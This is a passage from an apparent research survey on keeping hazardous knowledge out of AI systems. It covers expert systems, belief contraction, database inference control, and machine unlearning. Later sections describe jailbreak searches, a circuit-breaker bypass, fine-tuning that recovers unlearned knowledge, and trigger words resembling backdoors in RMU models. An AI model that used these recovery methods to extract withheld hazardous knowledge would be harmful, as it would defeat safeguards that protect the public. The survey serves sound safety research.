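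MYCIN was less reliable at the edge of its subject. It predated the discovery of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and McCarthy reports that it answered "unrecognized response" when a user entered a new bacterium. This is a fairly safe way to fail, because the doctor can see that something is missing. But for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN could represent the organism and the drug, but not the possibility that the patient would die during treatment.

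Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe this as a common weakness of programs like MYCIN, which focused on a single task and often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. McCarthy thought a doctor would notice the problem with the cholera advice. He was probably right, but that means MYCIN was safe partly because its users knew what it had left out. A designer who withholds dangerous knowledge may not be able to rely on users' knowledge in this way, because the users are often the people the designer wants to keep it from.

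### Why hospitals never used it

MYCIN's builders intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978, for reasons other than the quality of its advice. A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which the hospital's other computers could already have answered. The machines that could run MYCIN were expensive. *Major Lessons from This Work* also cites gaps in the program's knowledge, which limited it to a few narrow problems and made it poor value.

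Filling those gaps would have taken a lot of work. The retrospective calls acquiring knowledge the "critical bottleneck" in building such systems. Experts found it hard to state what they knew in the abstract, so programmers had to help them express it as rules, run test cases and correct the rules that gave bad results. The builders came to think that the method suited problems with a limited vocabulary and a fixed list of possible answers, which describes diagnosis but not planning or construction.

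Even a readable rule can be hard to understand. MYCIN's builders declined to publish its rules for doctors and students, explaining that the rules left out many of the causes connecting symptoms to conclusions. A rule that led straight from A to B might skip two intermediate steps in the reasoning. MYCIN could work without those steps, but a student who memorised the rule would not learn the medicine behind it.

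This has some appeal as a safeguard, because a system might give expert answers on a sensitive subject without containing the underlying science or teaching users much of it. However, the missing steps would also make the system harder to audit, since someone reading a bare rule from A to B may not realise what process it describes or what else a person could do with it.

Any safety benefit of these systems can only be inferred from how they are built. Almost none of them were designed to withhold hazardous knowledge, so their record includes no serious attempts to extract it. The inference is strong for MYCIN, because a few people could read all 450 rules and the program could not learn anything else by itself. It becomes weaker as the knowledge base grows.

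### Cyc and the price of common sense

Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who had taught at Stanford, began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common sense that people take for granted and that programs like MYCIN lacked. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that the team decided what to write by taking sentences at random and looking for things the writer had assumed readers would know. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. The team would then generalise this, for example to the rule that animals have heads, and enter it in a formal language.

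General rules spared the Cyc team from writing many specific ones. The team would have needed about a hundred million rules to state that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule that treats any two groups as separate unless one contains the other.

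Cyc was slow to build. In 1995 Lenat reported in *CYC* that about a hundred person-years had produced roughly a million hand-written axioms. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports more than 25 million rules and assertions, which took more than 2,000 person-years and cost a quarter of a billion dollars. That is about 10,000 entries per person-year by 1995 and 12,500 over the whole project. These rates are rough because the effort also went into software, but they suggest that Cyc did not get much faster to build as it grew.

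Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading, and then by doing its own experiments. He at first thought it would be ready by 1995, and later moved the date back. In *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025, Liu puts Cyc's total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and concludes that the project failed to reach intellectual maturity. According to the history, all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also offered.

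Cycorp's own account is much more favourable. The company claims hundreds of deployments for companies and government agencies, and says that Cyc can explain its conclusions step by step. There is no reason to doubt that Cyc could reason. Lenat and Marcus show how it would infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is probably smiling, using general rules such as that people love their children and smile when they are happy. But Cycorp's document supports the critical history on the larger ambition, because it describes understanding ordinary language as "the next frontier" more than 35 years after the project began.

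Most of Cyc is proprietary, which has made it hard for outsiders to judge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may explain Cyc's lukewarm reception among researchers. Explicit knowledge is also less useful as a safeguard when it is proprietary, because outsiders can't confirm that something is missing from a world model they aren't allowed to read.

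Cyc's makers wanted it to cover as much as possible, so it is not an example of omission. Cycorp gives every application the entire knowledge base apart from other customers' private information. To build a network security system, it had to add only one ten-thousandth to what Cyc contained, because Cyc already represented computer viruses, operating systems, and potential hackers and their motives. The common sense that MYCIN lacked consists largely of knowledge about people. A designer who adds it to prevent mistakes like the cholera advice therefore also removes much of the ignorance that a behaviourist genie requires.

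An auditor who searched Cyc's entries for a forbidden subject would face two further problems. Cyc looks up many facts in outside databases and on the web, so its own entries do not show everything it can use. It can also derive more conclusions from those entries than anyone could read. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps trillions of trillions.

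### World models that a language model writes

Language models can now do much of the writing. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), an agent explores an environment while a language model writes a Python program to predict each action's effect and reward. The agent refines the program with further experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finished world model takes little compute to use because it runs without calling the language model. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder also needs relatively little experience and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

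The environments have mostly been small. *PoE-World* (2025) argues that systems like WorldCoder struggle with anything more complicated than simple gridworlds, which are games played on a grid of squares, because they search for one large program that explains everything. PoE-World combines many small programs instead, each of which covers some part of how the world behaves. It multiplies their predictions together:

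P(next state) ∝ P₁(next state) × P₂(next state) × … × Pₙ(next state).

An outcome is therefore likely only if none of the programs assigns it a very low probability. After a brief demonstration, this approach produced world models good enough for planning in Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Those games are much richer than a gridworld, but they are still closed environments with fixed rules.

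The labour that held back MYCIN and Cyc has almost disappeared for the simplest environments. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote programs that simulated board games from their rules and some sample play. It refined its programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four until they predicted every tested move correctly. A standard search method using the Connect Four program then beat the same language model, playing directly, by 29 games to 1. All the paper's experiments cost about two dollars in total. As its title indicates, though, a program that passes such a test can still play badly, so testing on sample moves does not show that a world model is adequate.

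Other recent work extends the approach to harder settings. *Mind-Studio* (2026) deals with games in which the player sees only part of the game. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) represents websites as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent manages an open-ended visual world through a program, and a trained video model turns the program's output into realistic images. This design covers more, but it puts part of the system back into learned weights. An auditor could check the program for a forbidden subject, but not the video model.

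A further complication is that a language model writes the code. *Mind-Studio* tests general-purpose models for this job, including versions of Qwen, Gemini and Claude, which contain far more knowledge than the rules of a game. That knowledge may partly explain how quickly these systems learn, since a language model's training data probably covered Connect Four many times. The model could also add something to the program that the agent never observed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* discusses the division of labour between the language model that writes the code and the program that runs. It lists exact reproducibility and the possibility of formal verification as advantages, but does not present the division as a way to withhold knowledge from an agent.

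The division could serve that purpose if developers had the language model write the program once, audited it, and then deployed the program alone, so that the agent had only what was in the code. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) offers some support for this by observing that adjusting the numbers in a program cannot restore a mechanism the program never contained. An agent that could only adjust numbers therefore could not fill a gap in the structure of its world model.

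But most of these systems can do more than adjust numbers. *Mind-Studio* tests each new program against recorded experience and sends up to 20 wrong predictions back to the language model, which tries to repair the program. It does this at most three times. If developers had left out something that affects what the agent sees, such as the behaviour of its operators, the omission would cause wrong predictions. The language model would then try to correct them, and it already contains a great deal of knowledge about people. To preserve the omission, developers would have to review every repair or stop making repairs, and either way accept a world model that keeps making those mistakes.

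## What logic and database research prove about deleting a fact

Deleting the line that states a forbidden fact from an explicit world model is not enough if the remaining lines imply the fact, because the system will derive it again. For example, the library's rule-based system uses Ann's loan and two dates to derive that her book is overdue, so hiding that fact means removing something the library needs. Logicians have worked out how to remove a conclusion from a list of sentences, and database researchers have studied how to hide one from users who can query all the related facts.

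### Closure and contraction

A belief base is a set of sentences that a system holds in its own right, such as the facts and rules a programmer typed in. The logical closure of a base A, written Cn(A), is everything that follows from those sentences. Even a tiny base has an endless closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and who is therefore committed to the claim that either Shakespeare or Charles Dickens wrote it. Striking a sentence p from the base takes p off the list, but the system loses p only if

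p ∉ Cn(A \ {p}),

that is, only if p does not follow from what is left.

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) introduced the standard theory of removing beliefs, known as AGM. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes to legal codes, where repealing one provision achieves little if others still imply it. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains all its own logical consequences. Removing a belief p from K is called contraction and is written K ÷ p.

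A contraction must satisfy several postulates. The result must not imply p, unless p is a logical truth, which every set implies. (The fact that 333 is not prime, from Yudkowsky's puzzle, comes close to this exception.) The contraction must add nothing to K, and it must leave K unchanged if K didn't imply p. Contracting by logically equivalent sentences must give the same result, so nobody can get around a deletion by rewording the question.

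Contraction leaves the agent with no opinion about p. Revision adds a new belief and drops whatever contradicts it, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains. Eldan and Russinovich's altered model named a talking cat and a dragon as Harry Potter's friends. Giving a false answer in place of the true one is closer to revision and does not count as contraction.

The most disputed postulate is Recovery. Alchourrón and colleagues wanted contraction to lose as little as possible, so they required that anyone who removes p and then adds it back should have everything they started with:

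K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Recovery is a bad property for a safeguard because a single hint can restore all the deleted details. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child at all. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader goes back to believing in both the son and the daughter, because the contracted set still contains the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and a similar one about the daughter. Neither sentence reveals anything by itself, but each restores a detail once the reader learns that she had a child.

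When a fact is deleted from a belief base, which is an explicit list of sentences, adding it back may not restore the other facts deleted with it. Suppose the list contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". The second sentence implies the first, so deleting the first means deleting the second too. Adding the first back does not restore the second. This favours storing knowledge that may later need to be deleted in short, explicit lists, rather than in closed sets, which also contain everything their sentences imply.

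### Cutting every route to a conclusion

In 1994, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced kernel contraction, a method for belief bases. Fermé, Saez and Sanz restate its definitions. A p-kernel is a set of sentences from the base that implies p but would no longer imply it if any one of them were removed. An incision function picks at least one sentence from every p-kernel, and the contraction removes the sentences it picks.

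Take a base with five sentences:

- a: today is Sunday.
- a → p: if today is Sunday, the shop is closed.
- b: the owner is on holiday.
- b → p: if the owner is on holiday, the shop is closed.
- q: the shop sells tea.

The forbidden conclusion p is that the shop is closed. No sentence in the base states p outright, but two kernels imply it, {a, a → p} and {b, b → p}. Removing only a would leave p derivable from the second kernel. The smallest cuts therefore remove one sentence from each kernel, which gives four possible cuts.

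| Sentences removed | Sentences left | Permitted knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a → p, b → p, q | What day it is, and that the owner is away |
| a and b → p | a → p, b, q | What day it is, and that the owner's holidays close the shop |
| a → p and b | a, b → p, q | That the shop closes on Sundays, and that the owner is away |
| a → p and b → p | a, b, q | Both rules about when the shop closes |

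Everything these cuts destroy is knowledge the system was allowed to have. The tea survives every time because it belongs to neither kernel.

The number of ways to block a conclusion grows quickly with the number of ways to deduce it. If a conclusion follows from any of ten separate pairs of sentences, blocking it requires removing at least one sentence from each pair. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal sets of ten sentences to remove. In real knowledge, the routes to a conclusion also overlap and branch. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family tree with 48 rules of kinship, such as that a husband's child is also his wife's. For more than half of the relationships examined, the paper's algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would block the deduction.

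Logic alone doesn't determine which statements to remove. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are and giving up the least useful first. Laws should then usually be kept over single facts, because they explain more. For the shop, that means removing a and b and keeping both rules. This may be sensible for a scientist who has to give up a belief, but it is a poor choice for a system whose users can type in facts. A user who mentions that it is Sunday will get the forbidden conclusion immediately. If the developer removes the rules instead, the user has to know a rule, and in a technical subject rules are likely to be harder to come by than facts.

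However, a user can undo any of the four cuts with the right hint. A minimal cut removes only what is needed to block p, so restoring any removed sentence lets the system derive p again. For a margin of safety, a developer has to remove more than the minimum. Removing both facts and both rules would force a user to supply a fact and a matching rule, but the system would then know only that the shop sells tea.

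How knowledge is written down also affects what else is lost when a fact is deleted. The encyclopedia describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first, together with the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both sets of beliefs have the same logical consequences. But if both men give up the belief about the party, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob no longer has a view on her vote. A developer who expects to delete facts later therefore has a reason to store them independently, even though this makes the knowledge base longer.

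A program could plausibly list every kernel for a base the size of MYCIN's, but this isn't guaranteed for more expressive systems. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) reports that in every logic that can express infinitely many different statements, some contractions that the AGM postulates allow are uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry them out. But the paper also constructs computable contractions for a logic used to reason about time.

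### Forgetting a word and keeping the relation

Logicians use "forgetting" for a different operation, which removes a word from the system's vocabulary. The idea goes back to George Boole in 1854, and Lin and Reiter developed it for AI in 1994. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, give the definition for simple statements. To forget the symbol p in a theory T, write T out twice, once with p true and once with p false, and join the two versions with "or":

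forget(T, p) = T[p = true] ∨ T[p = false].

Suppose T says that rain implies wet and wet implies slippery, and the word to forget is "wet". If "wet" is true, the first rule holds automatically and the second reduces to "slippery". If "wet" is false, the second rule holds automatically and the first reduces to "no rain". The result is

forget(T, wet) = slippery ∨ ¬rain,

which is another way of writing "rain implies slippery". The word has gone, but the relation it supported is still there.

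Forgetting is meant to preserve every consequence of T that doesn't mention the forgotten symbol, and Delgrande (2017) treats this as a key assumption behind forgetting in general. A developer can therefore hide the middle step by forgetting it, but the theory will still show that one end leads to the other. Only the explanation for that connection is gone, much as MYCIN's rules leave out intermediate steps. To remove the connection, the developer would have to forget one of the ends. For example, forgetting "slippery" in the original theory leaves only "rain implies wet".

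Eiter and Kern-Isberner use rules for serving wine to show how forgetting differs from contraction. The rules are that either red or white wine must be on the table, fish requires white, and beef requires red. Contracting by "fish" changes nothing, because the rules don't imply that anyone is serving fish, whereas forgetting "fish" removes the rule about it.

Forgetting also works on individuals. A method that Delgrande proposed in 2014 replaces a person's name in the base with "someone", so "John is a student or a teacher" becomes "someone is a student or a teacher". All the consequences that don't name John remain, so, as with other kinds of anonymisation, anyone who knows independently that only John fits them can put the name back.

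Forgetting symbols one after another can also make the theory grow exponentially, unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. The rewritten theory may then be too long for an auditor to read, which weakens one of the main reasons for using an explicit world model.

### When a database gives away what it no longer holds

Database researchers call the same difficulty the inference problem. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, illustrate it with a company that stores each employee's team, job title, level, manager, location and salary band. One engineer, at level L4, wants the company to delete her salary band. Even if the company removes it from query results and wipes it from the disk, anyone who can see the table can work out that she is in band B4, because the other three employees at L4 are all in B4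 and the company's levels correspond to narrow pay bands. If the company deletes her level as well, they can still narrow her band to B4 or B5, because her manager's other staff are at L4 and L5.

Deleting more data closes these routes, but the choice of what to delete can also leak information. Suppose that team and job title predict pay only in bands B3 and above. If a system deletes them only when they would reveal a salary, the deletion shows that the hidden salary is probably in B3 or higher. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore distinguish what remains visible after a deletion from the pattern of the deletion, and find that most existing systems control only the first. A gap in an agent's world model could be informative in the same way if the model covers the rest of the subject thoroughly.

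Researchers have developed a guarantee that is weaker than ignorance of the deleted fact. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) requires that nobody can infer more about a value after its deletion than they could before the database stored it. If co-workers' records already revealed an employee's salary, they may still reveal it after the deletion. This standard is similar to the classical definition of unlearning, since both undo the effect of storing information but don't guarantee that it can't be inferred.

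Even this guarantee depends on a list of the ways in which data are connected. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues write Σ for the connections the system has on its list and Σ* for all those that really exist, and split the total leak accordingly:

Leak(Σ*) ≤ Leak(Σ) + Slack(Σ* \ Σ).

The deletion method controls the first term on the right. The second term covers every connection nobody thought of, and the system's owner can only estimate it or report it as a remaining risk. It can also grow, because new records may strengthen a connection that was too weak to matter at the time of deletion. An agent that keeps observing the world faces this risk all the time.

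### Answering questions without revealing a secret

In many cases the owner of a database needs to keep the secret and still answer questions about related matters. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet wrote about this problem in 1983, and the research that followed goes by the name of controlled query evaluation. The owner writes a policy that lists the secrets. A program called a censor then checks every answer before the user sees it, and lets a true answer through only if

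secret ∉ Cn(prior knowledge ∪ earlier answers ∪ this answer).

The earlier answers matter because facts that are harmless alone can together reveal a secret. Suppose the secret is that the engineer is in band B4. The censor can confirm either that everyone at L4 is in B4 or that the engineer is at L4, but not both to the same user.

When the true answer would reveal too much, the censor can refuse to answer or lie. If it refuses only when the true answer is dangerous, the refusal gives that answer away. For example, if the user already knows the rule about L4 and asks whether the engineer is at that level, "yes" would reveal the secret and "no" would not, so the user can infer "yes" from a refusal. A censor that relies on refusal therefore has to refuse whenever either answer would be dangerous, even if the true one is harmless.

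A lying censor avoids suspicious refusals but must keep its answers consistent. If the user knows that at least one of two secrets is true, the censor cannot deny both without the user noticing.

*Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares 12 versions of the problem. They differ in whether the user may learn that a secret is false or must not learn whether it is true or false, whether the user knows which subjects the policy protects, and whether the censor lies, refuses to answer or does some of each. The analysis assumes that the database is complete, so every question has a definite answer.

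A successful censor guarantees that the user cannot tell the real database from one without the secret. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) requires the answers to be the same as those from a database containing no secrets. This guarantee is strong because it holds however cleverly the user chooses the questions. It also resembles what a company would like from a hosted language model that contains dangerous knowledge and must not help anyone with it.

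But the promise holds only if the censor's model of what the user already knows is correct. A user who has learned the pay rule from a colleague can deduce the secret from an answer that the censor classified as safe. Two users can also combine answers that the censor gave them separately. The model of the user is often very simple. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability* (2020) assumes that the user knows at most the system's general rules and the answers it has given, and can only make strict deductions, but acknowledges that realistic cases may need a richer model. Bonatti's *A False Sense of Security* criticises the wider literature for saying too little about the attacker, and analyses weaknesses in several recent methods.

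Designers can allow for more background knowledge, as Bonatti and Sauro do in *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies* after describing several new attacks. But the more a user might know, the more answers become dangerous. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) warns that a censor may restrict users more than necessary, and looks for censors that answer as many questions as the policy allows. For a system open to the public, the cautious assumption is that almost any fact is known to somebody, and a censor built on that assumption would have to withhold a great deal.

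### How much applies to neural networks

The point about alternative routes also applies to language models, even though a model is not a list of sentences. Wu and colleagues observe that if a model has lost a fact but still answers questions about the facts that imply it, a user can collect those answers and deduce the missing fact themselves, even if the model is bad at logic. In their tests, unlearning methods either left enough behind to deduce the fact or also removed many unrelated facts.

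Their definition of successful removal uses the logicians' closure, requiring that the fact not follow from what the model retains under a fixed set of rules. As with databases, the fact may still follow from rules that nobody listed. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a broader target, the "forget-closure". For a mathematical theorem, this would include every paraphrase, every intermediate result that implies it and every longer chain of reasoning that leads to it. Someone might draw up a reasonable list for one theorem, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a subject as large as virology, and they would need to know every line of reasoning that leads to the dangerous parts.

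Kernel contraction itself cannot be applied to a neural network, because it works by removing separate sentences and a network's weights contain none. Developers also cannot choose between Abe's and Bob's ways of storing a belief, because training determines how the network stores information.

A network is not closed under logic either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models often make trivial errors when writing proofs, but recognise those errors when asked about the steps separately. A model can therefore hold all the premises of a forbidden conclusion and fail to draw it. This offers little protection, because rewording the question may be enough to get the conclusion.

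A network can also go beyond its closure, by guessing. Nothing in the salary table strictly implies that the engineer is in B4, but a good predictor would put the chance very high. For cases like this, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats entailment as a matter of degree. It considers the possible situations, or "worlds", in which a statement f is true and another statement g is false, adds up their probabilities, and subtracts the total from one:

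P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − Σ P(v), summed over worlds v where f is true and g is false.

If those worlds have a total probability of 0.1, then f entails g to degree 0.9. On this view, a deletion can make a forbidden answer less probable without ruling it out, so someone has to decide what probability is acceptable. The older theory is compatible with probabilities, since *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) proves that a suitable probability distribution over possible worlds can represent any AGM contraction, but nobody can write down such a distribution for a large language model.

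Unlearning can also violate the postulate about equivalent sentences. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) put copies of a small Llama model through six training sequences, then made each unlearn an undesired response. After four of the sequences, the model became less likely to produce the targeted wording but no less likely to produce a paraphrase. After the other two, both became less likely. Since the outcome depended on training history, two models that give the same answers beforehand may respond differently to the same deletion.

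Finally, a logician can determine whether p follows from a small base by trying to derive it. If a network fails to produce p, that does not show that p is absent, because the network may contain p without outputting it.

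## Tests of whether unlearning removes knowledge

A network can contain a fact without outputting it, so wrong answers alone cannot show that unlearning has worked. Researchers also need a standard for what a model without the knowledge would be like, and a test that can detect knowledge the model doesn't output. Most tests are attempts to recover the knowledge, and those published in 2024 largely succeeded.

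### The retrained model as the standard

Under the classical definition, a model that trained on all the data D and then unlearned the part F should be indistinguishable from one trained only on the rest, R. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual way of allowing a small difference between the two. For every set W of possible weights,

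P(Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · P(Train(R) ∈ W) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 11 percent. The formula comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person is in the data.

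*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the retrained model the field's de facto gold standard, but hardly anyone can check whether a method meets it for a large language model. Checking requires retraining, the expense developers hope to avoid by unlearning, and it takes many retrained models because the standard is defined in terms of probabilities. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all methods with a proof of similarity to a retrained model were built for older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and do not carry over directly to generative AI. Research on language models therefore relies on test scores.

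By this definition, a perfectly unlearned model is equivalent to a filtered one, so unlearning can only make a model as safe as filtering would. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with dangerous knowledge, because a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A model that had perfectly unlearned every document about those molecules could still work out the formulas, and removing high-school chemistry as well would be far too broad.

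Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a score for how much a model owes to a single training example x:

mem(x) = P(correct on x, if trained with x) − P(correct on x, if trained without x).

A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" gets a high score, because only a model that trained on that photograph would call it a chair, while an ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero. Classical unlearning removes only what the score measures, so a model that has perfectly unlearned an ordinary cat photograph will still recognise the cat.

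Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. The standard for unlearning would then be a model retrained without any example of the concept, including examples that the developers did not put in the forget set. This broader aim is the useful one for dangerous knowledge, because removing ten virology papers from a model that trained on ten thousand achieves very little. But they concede that developers may be unable to identify every example of a concept in their data, in which case nobody can train the comparison model.

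*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* argues that the field should aim to control what a model outputs rather than to remove knowledge, and Bogen and colleagues also suspect that outputs are what most interested parties care about. That aim is reasonable for a hosted model, but users of an open-weight model can try to undo the controls, so it matters a great deal whether the knowledge has gone.

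### RMU and circuit breaking

Many of the recovery tests target Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method in the published version of the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise, whereas the method in the paper's first version pushed it towards that of a novice.

The developers start with a collection of hazardous text, such as research papers on dangerous biology, and a collection of harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles. They also keep a frozen copy of the original model. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use to predict the next token. The developers choose a layer and pick a random direction u, which, as *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* notes, stays the same throughout training. They then fine-tune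 the model to minimise L_forget + α · L_retain. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the two terms as

L_forget = E[ Σ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² ], over the tokens t of hazardous text,

L_retain = E[ Σ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² ], over the tokens t of harmless text.

M_new(t) is the activations of the model being changed, M_old(t) is those of the frozen copy, and E is an average over the texts. L_forget is small when hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, a meaningless signal of strength c. L_retain is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. After training, a question about hazardous biology produces noise in the chosen layer, so the later layers don't have the information they need to produce an answer.

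Neither term measures whether the weights still encode a fact. A model can satisfy both by detecting hazardous text and scrambling its own activations, without changing the stored facts. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) provides some evidence that this happens. It found that a single word from the forget domain in an otherwise harmless question can make such a model misbehave. The paper compares these words to backdoor triggers, which are inputs that switch on a hidden behaviour.

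Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful replies in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, treat RMU's random target as one option but prefer to make the new activations on harmful text as unlike the old ones as possible. Their main loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(M_new, M_old)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A retain term, as in RMU, protects harmless text. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with the two terms weighted equally. Averaged over ten conditions, most of them jailbreaks, the method cut the rate at which Llama-3-8B produced harmful replies from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no loss on general tests. But its purpose is to interrupt harmful output, not to remove knowledge. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting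 the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reported a 100 percent success rate for a stronger version of one of the attacks in the original tests, while allowing that the result might not carry over to more realistic threats.

On ordinary tests, both methods seem to work. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied them to two models using the hazardous biology papers that come with WMDP. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, all of MMLU, and MMLU's college medicine questions. Random guessing gives 25 percent.

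| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unaltered | 67.5 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 30.9 | 56.9 | 44.3 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breaking | 28.0 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, unaltered | 71.0 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 27.8 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking | 29.2 | 53.7 | 43.0 |

These results depend heavily on the text that defines the forget domain. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert collection with lists of key facts that a language model had written from a single keyword, RMU caused no forgetting and left Llama's biology score at 71.2 percent. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained ability into one score, which RMU clearly improved on only one of four models. A developer who uses RMU therefore has to check each time whether it has even stopped the model from giving correct answers.

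### Getting the knowledge back

Early claims for unlearning were strong. In 2024, Li and colleagues claimed that these methods remove hazardous knowledge from a model "altogether". They tested their first version on a 34-billion-parameter model, using an automated search for jailbreaks. The search got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end processor. Li and colleagues also found that probes trained on the altered model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. However, the jailbreak experiment used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The probe results are also weak evidence, because later work found that jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge from RMU models on which probes fail.

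*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* tested whether fine-tuning would restore knowledge of Harry Potter to the Llama 2 model from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove it, and to what extent. Their unlearning had lowered the model's "Familiarity" score by 77 percent. The score is based on GPT-4's judgement of how far the model's completions reflect knowledge of the books. The paper reports fine-tuning the altered model on 800 sentences from the first three books, about 1 percent of the series, and in a separate experiment on 8,000 sentences. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences brought its Familiarity close to that of the original Llama 2, although a copy of the original fine-tuned on the same sentences still scored higher than the altered model.

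This result is hard to interpret because the sentences were themselves about Harry Potter, so even a model that had never been trained on the books would have learned something from them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, criticise such tests for lacking a baseline. We can't tell whether a model has relearned a subject quickly or slowly without knowing how much training a model that had never learned it would need.

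Deeb and Roger begin with a definition that applies to one fact at a time. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and general knowledge would not help a model choose between 1948 and 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the organisation had instead been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance. Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to estimate it.

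"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" describes an experiment in which Llama 3 8B was made to unlearn a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning when one event happened doesn't help anyone date an unrelated one, so the fine-tuning could not have taught the model the test answers. If the model gets them right, the information must have stayed in its weights, and the unlearning had only kept the model from using it. This also answers the objection that a model might reconstruct a subject from a little text about it, since these facts can't be worked out from one another.

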